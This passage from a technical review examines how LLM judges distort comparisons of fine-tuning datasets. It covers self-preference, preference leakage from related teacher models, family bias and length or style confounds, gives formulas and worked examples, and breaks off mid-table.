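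Changing the style of the answers can still reduce self-preference a lot. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in one shared style, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own answers by 7.2 points, down from 18.7. Training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both. If a student acts as judge, its fine-tuning dataset may therefore affect how much it overrates its own answers as well as how good they are.

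### Preferring a right answer and preferring a wrong one

Questions with known answers make it easier to tell merit from bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, factual questions from MMLU, and programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven judges, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The analysis kept only the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and used two measures:

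justified share = times the judge picked its own right answer / times it picked its own answer

harmful rate = times the judge picked its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong

Strong models did well on the first measure. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on mathematics, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. Models that solved more problems were better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three subjects. But Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 86% on mathematics and 73% on MMLU, and stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates on both subjects.

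These results are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that, on 100 questions that only one of two models answers correctly, the judge is right on 95 and its rival on 5. If the judge picks itself on 93 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5, its justified share is 93 out of 97, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 80%. Someone comparing a strong model with a weak one would hardly notice the 4 mistakes. Such mistakes matter much more when two students are nearly equal, because each is then right on about half of the questions that only one of them answers correctly.

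### The evaluator-quality baseline

The harmful rate has a flaw of its own. It counts only questions that the judge got wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges are unreliable on such questions even when other models wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this, which they call the evaluator-quality baseline:

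1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong and a reference model's answer is right.
2. Ask the judge to compare the two, and record the probability it gives to a vote for its own answer.
3. Find another model that also got the question wrong. Put that model's answer in place of the judge's, keep the reference answer, and record the probability again. If several models qualify, average over them.
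4. Subtract the second probability from the first. The result is the extra support that the judge gives to a wrong answer when the answer is its own.
5. Average these differences over all the questions, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average is above zero.

For questions without a known answer, a verdict from other models or from a stronger one decides which answer is inferior.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. That is a self-preference of 20 points, though only 20 questions qualified for the comparison. Llama 3.1 70B showed no self-preference, giving its own wrong answers 28.3% and other models' wrong answers slightly more.

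Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 comparisons across four earlier studies. Only 51% of the earlier results stayed statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, so even the effects that remain significant are usually much smaller. The news summary results that made the recognition theory famous held up especially poorly. When GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured other models' inferior summaries, by 18 points on one collection and 23 on the other.

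However, on MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points, and all five Qwen2.5 models remained significantly biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference, but the benefit was inconsistent when retested with the baseline, and some Qwen models became more biased.

The other model's wrong answer may not be as wrong as the judge's. When the researchers tested this by using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and only models of similar ability, the results were consistent but noisier. The baseline may also remove too much. If judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it, they will favour some of the substituted answers too, and the subtraction will remove that effect along with the ordinary mistakes.

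In a comparison of datasets, the judge's bias toward its own answers is more dangerous than its ordinary mistakes, which tend to affect both students alike. The bias helps only one student, so it can reverse the result.

### The double-difference measure

Most open-ended work has no known answers, but comparing a judge's scores with those of other judges can still reveal a bonus for its own answers. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research assistant. Three judges scored each result from 0 to 10 without being told which model had produced it. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models being scored.

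GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own work an average of 7.90, while the other two judges gave it 8.10. On those figures alone it looks modest. But it was also a harsh judge, giving the other eight models an average of 5.06 where its peers gave them 6.09. The double difference takes this into account:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average for others) − (peers' score for it − peers' average for others)

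For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is (7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 2.84 − 2.01, or +0.83 points. For Grok 4.5, it is (7.26 − 6.11) − (6.80 − 5.76) = 1.15 − 1.04, or +0.11 points.

The first subtraction in each bracket removes the judge's general severity, and subtracting the second bracket removes the real quality difference, as estimated from the peers' scores. The bonus of 0.83 was large enough to affect which model won. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points in the average of the three judges' scores, but the other two judges both ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

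The measure assumes that a harsh judge takes about the same number of points off everyone, which wasn't true here. GPT-5.6 Sol marked weak models down by as little as 0.37 points, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. It marked down the three unrelated models closest to it in quality by an average of 1.52 points, and itself by only 0.21. Measured against those three, its bonus is 1.31 points instead of 0.83. The formula also can't show which judge is right, and no human scored the results. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed real faults in Claude Opus 5's work that the other judges missed.

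### Eleven models grading one another

With more judges, the same idea becomes a grid. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, tested eleven open models on questions about images, and had each of them grade all eleven models' answers. Each cell of the resulting 11-by-11 matrix holds the accuracy that one judge reports for one model. To isolate the bonus, they calculated

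residual = cell − model's average over all judges − judge's average over all models + average of the whole grid

All eleven models had a positive residual when grading themselves, averaging 2.6 percentage points. The residual was 12.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, and smallest for Ministral-3-8B, at 0.5. The judges had a reference answer, so providing one doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in every image-reading judge it tested, with and without references.

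The residuals slightly understate the bonus because the formula subtracts averages that include the self-graded cell. In a full grid of n models, the double difference equals the residual multiplied by (n / (n − 1))². For eleven models the factor is 1.21, which brings the average bonus to 3.1 points and the weakest model's bonus to 15.6.

### Self-preference in medical answers

Newer and much stronger models favour their own answers too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 0.32 places (Qwen3.8 27B) to 2.94 places (GPT-5.6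 Sol).

Other measures gave quite different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It is probably another harsh judge that marks down its own answers but marks down other models' answers more. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the outside judges also ranked its answers best, at about 2.0 on average. That left room to raise them by only about one place, and Claude Opus 5 raised them by 0.97.

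Hiding the authors' names, a common precaution, made little difference in this study. On 200 questions, the average bonus was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Dropping the scoring criteria didn't help either. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to disagree with the rest. A judge will also tend to agree with the medical claims in its own answer, and the study had no baseline like Roytburg and colleagues' to distinguish this tendency from poor judgement.

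### How a larger bonus for the weaker student hides a gain

Suppose Student A answers 60% of the questions correctly and Student B 50%, as in the earlier example, but each student grades its own answers. If self-grading adds 2 points to Student A's score and 12 to Student B's, both score 62%, and the better dataset appears to have no advantage.

The bonuses in the image study differ by more than that. When the models saw the whole image, Ministral-3-8B scored 46.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 40.8% by majority verdict of the eleven judges. Adding each model's self-grading residual to its score would give 46.8% and 53.7%, reversing their order. This is only an illustration, because the residuals cover all the ways the study presented the images, not just the whole-image condition.

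Weaker models do not always get the larger bonus. Ministral-3-8B was the second-weakest model in the image study and had the smallest bonus. In the medical study, the model with the lowest-ranked answers also had the smallest bonus. The evidence that weaker models get a larger bonus is stronger for very small judges paired with a much better model. When Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models with Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter version overrated its own answers by 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1.

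Most of that 41.7 points probably has nothing to do with whose answer it was. Roytburg and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8%, and gave other models' inferior answers almost exactly the same. It was choosing close to randomly, and random choice gives any model a win rate of 50%, which is far too high for a model that should lose nearly every time.

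This kind of noise can reverse a comparison between datasets even if neither student favours its own text. Suppose both students compare their own answers with those of the same strong model. Student A picks the winner at random 20% of the time and Student B does so 50% of the time, but both are otherwise accurate.

| | True win rate | Random verdicts | Reported win rate | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
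| Student A | 30% | 20% | 34% | +4 |
| Student B | 20% | 50% | 35% | +15 |

Student A is 10 points better but finishes 1 point behind. If one outside judge graded both students and gave random verdicts half the time, their scores would be 40% and 35%, which halves the gap but keeps the right order. A panel of judges can be more accurate than a single judge. In a check of 400 conversations from the image study, the majority verdict of the eleven models matched human graders 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

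## When the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data

A judge can favour a student model's answers even if it didn't write them. If GPT-4o writes a fine-tuning dataset, a student trained on it picks up some of GPT-4o's habits, and GPT-4o may give the student a higher score for those habits. Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for score inflation caused by a relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data.

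Their formal definition compares two judges, J and J′. J is related to the student's teacher, J′ is not, and both are equally good at assessing answers. Preference leakage then means that, averaged over the student's answers,

score from J > score from J′

As written, this inequality would also hold if J were more lenient. In their experiments, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by having the judges choose between two students.

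A teacher and a judge can be related in three ways: they can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Models in the same family usually share much of their design and pre-training data. In each case, if the judge is related to only one of the two teachers, the judge's error differs between the two datasets.

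### Measuring leakage by swapping judges

Li and colleagues trained two base models on each of three datasets, producing six students. For each base model, they compared the three students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard. The teachers acted as judges, so each pair got a verdict from each student's own teacher.

To summarise the two verdicts, they devised the preference leakage score. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to student i, where student i learned from model i. Then

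AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

score = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

Suppose student i wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the first term is 20%. If student j also wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the second term is 20% too, and the score is 20%.

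The formula is simpler than it looks. If there are no ties, and student i wins a share a under its own teacher and b under the other, with m as the average of a and b, it reduces to

score = (a − b) / [4m(1 − m)]

For two evenly matched students, m is about one half and the denominator is about 1, so the score is about the number of percentage points by which the judges disagree. In the AlpacaEval comparison described earlier, the student trained on GPT-4o's data won 55.1% under GPT-4o and 36.8% under Gemini 1.5. The judges disagree by 18.3 points, and the score is 18.4%. When one student is far better than the other, the same disagreement produces a higher score. For example, win rates of 95% and 85% give a score of 28%, although the judges are only 10 points apart.

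The score can't show which judge is right or how large the true gap is. Suppose experts would prefer student i at a rate t, judge i adds p points to its own student, and judge j adds q points to its own. Then a = t + p and b = t − q, so

a − b = p + q

and the true rate t has dropped out. In the example with 60% and 40%, experts might prefer student i 60% of the time, in which case judge i is exactly right and judge j is off by 20 points. They might also prefer it 50% of the time, with both judges off by 10, or 40%, with only judge i at fault. The score is 20% in all three cases. It also misses any bias that the judges share. If both give student i 60% when experts would split evenly, the score is zero.

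Identifying which judge is biased requires human labels. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. Relative to those votes, Gemini 1.5 favoured its own students the most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3. With 100 questions, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so these results support only a rough ordering.

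### Which pairs of judges disagree

In the main experiment and a later extension with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores ranged from nearly 28% to slightly below zero. These are averages over the two benchmarks:

| Teachers that also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
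| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Preference leakage is common but not universal. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave nearly the same verdicts on each other's students, and so did Llama 3.3 and Claude. Llama 3.3 has a large leakage score only when paired with Gemini 1.5. The annotators found Gemini the most biased of the three original judges and Llama the least, so most of that disagreement probably comes from Gemini.

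Other work also finds that the bias depends on the model family. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and used the same nine models as judges. They fitted a regression in which a judge's score depends on the human score, the judge's general severity, a bonus for its own answers and a bonus for its family's answers. GPT and Claude judges gave their own families a bonus, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The study did not train a student model, but its results fit the small scores that Li and colleagues found for Llama.

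The direction of Li and colleagues' main result is well supported. When they resampled the Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was clearly above zero with both base models (p < 0.001), but the score for GPT-4o and Llama was not. Three repeats of the Mistral experiment gave very similar scores, though the paper doesn't say whether the students were retrained each time. A version in Chinese, with Qwen-3-8B as the base model, gave an average of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

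The size of the effect is much less certain. Rewording the judge's instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 16.5%. The paper also gives two Arena-Hard scores for the Mistral students of Llama and Gemini, 13.1% in the main results and 7.4% in the significance test, without explaining the difference. All the judges date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how biased a current judge would be.

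Smaller students mostly had higher scores. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, the average was 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with one billion parameters and 23.4% for one with eight billion. Among Qwen 2.5 students, the average peaked at 35.4% for the three-billion-parameter model and was 27.9% for the fourteen-billion one. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model learns mainly the surface features that recur throughout its training data, such as formatting. If so, the risk is greatest in the cheap small-model experiments researchers often run before committing to a dataset.

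### How close the relationship has to be

Picking a different model from the teacher's family as judge helps, but how much it helps depends on the model. Li and colleagues varied the relationship for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher descends from judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher descends from judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
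| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For the two rows on descent, each fine-tuned Mistral student wrote a new dataset, and a fresh Mistral model was trained on it. The original teachers then judged these second-generation students. GPT-4o had written none of the text its second-generation student was trained on, yet the average score was almost as high as in the original experiment. A researcher who checked only which model wrote the dataset would find a Mistral model and miss the connection to GPT-4o.

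The same-series test replaced the judges GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the different-series test used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the low different-series score of 2.8% to differences in design and training data. But the different-series judges were also weaker models, and a judge that picks at random on half the questions will show only half its bias. Noisier judging may explain some of the drop from 8.9% to 2.8%, perhaps a large part.

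*Who Judges Matters* (2026) provides stronger evidence on families. It had models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts. Every family got more support from its own judge than from the other three judges. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The paper distinguishes this effect from preference leakage, because the experiment didn't involve training a student on the output of a judge's relative.

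Measuring a judge's bias toward its own model family requires comparing how different judges score that family. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for others makes the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's the worst. Comparing different judges on the same family shows that Qwen and Yi each got a bonus of 7.6 points from their own judge. The preference leakage score also avoids this problem because it compares the win rates that two judges give the same student model.

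Newer commercial models behave in a similar way. In their study of medical answers, Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it mixes self-preference with preference for the related model. But judges ranked their own answers about 1.22 places too high, which, averaged over the two answers, accounts for only about half of the family effect. This suggests that they also favored the related model.

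### How much data it takes, and what kind of training

Real datasets often mix sources. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and set the teacher's share to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The rest came either from people or from a variety of other models. The score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared. Even a few thousand answers from the judge's family may therefore tilt a close comparison, though by less than a larger share would.

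The training method also matters. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, gave the 23.6% mentioned earlier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the student two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely, gave 5.2%. Putting four of the teacher's examples into the prompt, with no training, gave −2.7%.

The four- or fivefold drop in leakage can't be attributed to DPO alone, because the experiment also changed the teacher's role. Under supervised fine-tuning, the teacher wrote the answers. For DPO, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on answers written by people, then had the teacher choose the better of two sampled answers, so none of the training text came from the teacher. The lower score may therefore mean that most of the leakage comes from the teacher's wording and layout, and DPO on pairs that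 include the teacher's own answers could leak much more. The lower figure is not a reliable estimate for comparing two synthetic datasets unless the teachers only chose between answers.

### What the judge responds to

Hiding the connection between judge and student might help if judges favoured their students because they recognised them. Li and colleagues tested whether judges could recognise their students by showing each judge an answer and asking whether one of its students had written it. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Llama 3.3 41.8% and Gemini 1.5 53.2%. The researchers also showed each judge two answers and asked which came from its student. Guessing would give 50% on this task, and GPT-4o got 52.0%, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%.

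Li and colleagues describe these results as close to guessing, which is fair for GPT-4o and Gemini, but Llama's 29.8% is well below chance. Llama may have detected a real difference between the answers and attributed it to the wrong student. None of the judges could reliably identify its own student, so recognition can't easily explain the bias.

Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify which teacher's student had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites other work that also found that students often keep identifiable traces of their teachers. A judge could respond to these traces without being able to name their source.

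To see which traces matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind of surface feature at a time while keeping the content. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. The effect was weaker for the students of Llama and Gemini, whose score fell from 18.8% to 14.6% without style, 14.5% without formatting, and 18.2% with different wording.

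Surface features therefore account for part of the leakage, perhaps half in one pair and a quarter in the other. The experiment removed only one feature at a time, so it doesn't show how much leakage would remain with all three removed. It also lacked a control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without targeting any feature. Passing every answer through one model probably makes the answers more alike, which would lower the score whichever feature the instructions mentioned.

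Predictability is a likely link between these features and the judge's verdict. *Who Judges Matters* reports that each word or part of a word was, on average, about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Accounting for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't establish cause, because predictable text may also be better. If predictability does sway judges, it would also help a student that has learned to write like its teacher.

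Leakage also varies with the type of question. Li and colleagues found the least on mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong, and more on writing and programming, where several good answers are possible. This suggests that the judge's preferences matter most when correctness alone doesn't determine which answer is better.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with GPT-4 as judge, using comparisons that people had already labelled. They measured what they call error bias:

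error bias = share of the other side's wins that the judge gives to the favoured side − share of the favoured side's wins that the judge gives to the other side

A judge whose mistakes fall evenly on both sides scores zero. GPT-4 scored 17.8 at baseline. Instructing it to be impartial gave 18.3, paraphrasing gave 18.7, and having it reason step by step gave 15.6. Estimating one overall correction from held-out examples raised the score slightly, to 20.7. Only contextual calibration, which estimates a separate correction for each kind of comparison from similar held-out examples, lowered it substantially, to 7.3.

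This agrees with the earlier lesson about labelled answers, that a correction works best when it comes from cases like the ones being judged. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper describes the comparisons inconsistently. The main text says that one answer came from a student of GPT-4, while an appendix says that GPT-4's own answers were compared with those of its students. If the appendix is right, the favoured side was GPT-4 itself and the experiment measured self-preference.

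### Evidence from public leaderboards

Li and colleagues looked for preference leakage outside their own experiments by comparing two leaderboards. LMArena ranks models by human votes, and AlpacaEval 2.0 ranks them by GPT-4's judgments. If GPT-4 favours models that learned from GPT answers, those models should rank higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. Three Vicuna models, which learned from the GPT series, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Preview, whose answers were judged by GPT-4 itself, ranked one place higher.

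This is weak evidence. The average of 1.33 places comes to four places in total across three models on a list of 41. Li and colleagues don't report how far the other models moved, and a shift of a place or two is unremarkable when the two leaderboards use different questions and different judges. GPT-4 might also have liked the Vicuna models' answers for a reason unrelated to their teacher, such as length. Li and colleagues chose Vicuna because few developers document which model taught theirs, which also makes it hard to get much better evidence from public leaderboards.

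### A null result from dental coaching

The most recent test, the dental hygiene study from October 2026, found no consistent leakage. DeShong and colleagues trained three versions each of two base models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written entirely by Claude Sonnet 5. All six versions answered the same 200 new scenarios, and five judges scored the answers on seven criteria, including correctness, safety and whether they contained invented claims.

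The researchers had no models trained on another teacher's data to compare with, so they tested for bias indirectly. They subtracted the scores given by GPT-6.1 Sol, an unrelated judge, from those given by Claude Sonnet 5.5. If more training on Claude's data makes a Claude judge more favourable, this difference should grow from the smallest training set to the largest. They decided to count it as bias only if it grew for both base models.

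That never happened. Nine of the 14 changes, one for each combination of base model and criterion, were statistically clear, with three in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction. On correctness, Claude's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 5.9 to 16.8 points for the Qwen student but shrank from 20.0 to 14.8 points for the Granite student. These results look more like differences between the students than a consistent bias in the judge.

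But the test could easily miss preference leakage. Suppose the Claude judge adds 5 points to every student that learned from Claude. Those points are in the scores at both 1,000 and 3,800 examples, so subtracting one score from the other removes them. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect a constant bias. It can only detect a bias that keeps growing after the first 1,000 examples, and a student may well have picked up most of Claude's style by then. Li and colleagues' mixing experiment varied the teacher's share of the data while keeping the total the same, whereas in DeShong and colleagues' test the teacher's share was 100% at every size.

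Several other features would make a real effect hard to see. The judge was related to the teacher but was not the same model, a difference that cut the score by more than half in Li and colleagues' experiments. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an awkward control, because it was the strictest of the five judges on four of the seven criteria and often flagged invented claims that no other judge flagged. For correctness and completeness, every judge compared the answers with a reference that Claude had written, so even an unrelated judge may have favoured answers similar to Claude's. Each version was also trained only once, so chance differences between training runs can't be separated from other effects.

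Claude Sonnet 5.5's higher marks aren't evidence of leakage either. It gave the fully trained Granite student 88.0% for correctness, where GPT-6.1 Sol gave 73.0%, but two of the three unconnected local judges were even more generous. (The third gave 85.7%.)

The study also checked whether judges favour a student because of its base model. A Qwen judge and a Granite judge each scored both students, with Gemma, which is related to neither, as the control. In 14 comparisons, neither judge clearly favoured the student from its own model family. The one clear difference was in the opposite direction, on correctness, where the Qwen judge scored the Qwen student 3.6 points below the Granite student and Gemma scored it 1.5 points above. These results are mildly reassuring about judges that share a family with the base model, but with 200 answers per student, the study could have missed a bias of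 two or three points.

To test the teacher's influence directly, the researchers would need a second dataset, written by a GPT model for the same scenarios and used with the same training recipe. They could then compare how Claude and GPT judges rank the two students, as Li and colleagues did.

### Judges that learned from another model's verdicts

Some researchers avoid commercial judges and fine-tune a small open model to grade instead. This is cheaper and gives them more control, but the training data for the judge usually consists of verdicts and written feedback from GPT-4, so the small judge can learn to favor the same kinds of answers that GPT-4 favors.

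In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) study judges trained on the verdicts of another model, the teacher. Such a judge picks the teacher's answers much more often than those answers are better, which they call teacher preference bias. (The teacher here trained the judge, not the models it grades.) To measure the bias, they trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and another on GPT-3.5's verdicts about the same answers. They then tested both on OffsetBias, a collection of answer pairs in which GPT-4 deliberately wrote the worse answer, for example by drifting off topic or including factual errors.

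When the worse answer came from GPT-4, Mistral picked the better one 32.2% of the time before any training as a judge. A copy trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts did so 26.9% of the time, and a copy trained on GPT-4's verdicts 18.2%. Yet on ordinary comparisons, the copy trained on GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people slightly more often than the other copy, by 70.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench and 58.3% to 56.5% on votes from Chatbot Arena. A researcher who chose between the two by their agreement with people would therefore have picked the one that more often preferred GPT-4's bad answers.

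The difference between the two trained judges is better evidence of GPT-4's influence than their low scores are. GPT-4 wrote its bad answers to look convincing, so they would fool many judges with no connection to it, and even the untrained Mistral did worse than chance. But both trained judges saw the same answers, and learning from GPT-4 lowered the score by 8.7 points.

The bias comes partly from the written feedback. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's feedback still did worse than the one trained on GPT-3.5's (18.0% against 23.0%). In the cases they examined, GPT-4's feedback praised features typical of its own answers, such as depth and extensive citation. The small judge learned to reward these features even when an answer was off topic.

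Their remedy adds a second model, which should have no bias towards GPT-4's answers. It helps filter out doubtful verdicts, then checks both answers for serious flaws and revises the feedback. This raised accuracy on OffsetBias to 39.1%, the best result in the study but still below chance. GPT-4 was the only teacher they studied, and they tested its own answers, not those of students that had learned from it. A reasonable guess is that a judge taught by GPT-4 would also favour those students, since Li and colleagues found that a preference survives a second generation of training, but the two experiments don't establish this.

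This makes it harder to find a neutral judge for comparing datasets. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, requires every judge to come from a different vendor than the student it grades, and presents this as a structural safeguard against family preference. But the rule would still let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model fine-tuned entirely on GPT-4o's outputs. It would also allow an open judge that had learned to grade from GPT-4. A judge used to compare training data needs to be unrelated to the base model and to both teachers (the models that wrote the datasets), and checking this includes checking what the judge itself was trained on.

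## Length, format and style that a dataset teaches

A judge with no connection to the base model or to either teacher can still favour one dataset because of how the student trained on it writes. Fine-tuning changes a model's writing much faster than its knowledge. A student trained on long answers with headings and bullet points will soon write the same way, whether or not its knowledge has improved. If the judge favours that style, the student's score goes up.

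### When style is part of quality

Good style is often worth something. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and well-qualified human graders would give credit for them. Style becomes a confound when the judge gives more credit than those graders would:

style error = judge's bonus for a style − human graders' bonus for the same style

Suppose two answers contain the same facts and only one uses bullet points. If people pick the bulleted answer 60% of the time and the judge picks it 90% of the time, the judge's error is 30 percentage points.

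Whether style should count also depends on why someone is comparing the datasets. A company building a chat assistant may want the style that a dataset teaches, but a researcher who wants to know which dataset teaches more medicine does not. An advantage in style is also a poor reason to choose a dataset if one sentence in a prompt can produce it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to answer "with as much detail as possible", and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%.

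### What a student picks up first

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared the small models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated about 70% of the best small model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The students quickly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning, 50% after training on 20 million tokens, and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% within the first 20 million tokens.

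On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, however, accuracy fell from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion one. GPT-4 as judge showed the same trends as the crowd workers, so checking their ratings against a model's would not have revealed the problem.

The fall may exaggerate how much the students forgot. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, and a model trained to chat may put the right answer inside a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with such tests. They also found that fine-tuning on 6,000 synthetic examples written to resemble Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model to 27%, though some of that improvement may come from learning to answer in a few words. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a student's accuracy, but broad conversational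 data mostly improved its style.

### Twelve datasets and one judge

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of twelve instruction datasets. GPT-4 compared every student's answers to 805 questions with those of text-davinci-003. These are five of the twelve:

| Training data | Length of training answers (Alpaca = 1) | MMLU | Win rate |
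|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 0.5 | 50.6% | 3.2% |
| Alpaca | 1.0 | 45.0% | 21.9% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 2.5 | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | 3.3 | 43.3% | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 5.5 | 49.3% | 70.5% |

Flan V2, a collection of older language tasks with very short answers, gave the best MMLU score of all twelve and the worst win rate. The Open Assistant student was barely better than the model before fine-tuning on MMLU (42.3%) but won most of its comparisons. Across the students, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer.

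That correlation is striking, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged answers by length alone, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues don't believe it did. A one-line reply to a request for travel advice deserves to lose. The datasets also differ in size, subject and source, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate.

The two Alpaca datasets make a cleaner pair because they have the same number of examples and use the same instructions. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised MMLU by 1.9 points and the win rate by 41.2 points. GPT-4's answers were surely better, but they were also two and a half times as long, and GPT-4 was the judge, so nobody can tell from the win rate how much of the gain is real.

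Human grading gave another reason to doubt the win rates. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture that included GPT answers had a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-made data (43.4%). But the larger model seemed to do better when people checked whether each answer met the request without significant errors or repetition.

### The thousand longest answers

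If judges like long answers, choosing training examples by length alone should do well. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tried this with the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. They trained Llama 2 7B on them and compared the result with three other students, using GPT-4 as judge:

| Opponent's training data | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
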